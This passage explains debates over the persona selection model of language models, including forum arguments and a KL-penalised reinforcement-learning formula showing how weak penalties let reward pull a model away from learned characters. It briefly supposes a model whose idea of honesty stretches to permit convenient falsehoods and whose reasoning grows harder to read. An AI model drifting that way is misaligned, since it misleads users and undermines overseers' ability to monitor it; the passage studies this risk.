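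Much heavier reinforcement learning could make both accounts incomplete. Some online discussions of the persona selection model object that such training distorts the Assistant instead of switching to another character. A model rewarded for finishing tasks might keep describing itself as honest while its concept of honesty expanded to allow convenient falsehoods. The Assistant might eventually change so much that it resembled no one in the pretraining text. The forum post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* accepts that weak reinforcement learning may look like persona selection but argues that the strong kind does not. Its main evidence is that models' written reasoning can become harder for people to read, which would be odd if training only chose among human-like characters.

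Another post, *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts persona selection as roughly true of current models. It argues that reinforcement learning also builds machinery, largely unrelated to any persona, for proposing, comparing and choosing answers. A persona could still influence which answers the model proposes and which one it chooses.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning suggests how selection could give way to something else. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting probabilities. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible result of training is

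new P(reply) ∝ old P(reply) × exp(reward / β)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of evidence. Suppose an ordinary reply in the Assistant's character starts with a probability of 99.9% and earns a reward of 0.9, while a strange but more effective one starts at 0.1% and earns 1. If the penalty's strength, β, is 0.1, the strange reply's probability rises only to 0.3%, but if β is 0.01, it rises to 96%. The weaker the penalty, the further a small gain in reward can move the model from the characters it had already learned.

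Marks and colleagues agree that more post-training could make models less like personas, although they did not notice their theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when such training grew substantially. Tests of consistency within a conversation might miss the change, because a model with a distorted idea of honesty could apply it the same way in every reply.
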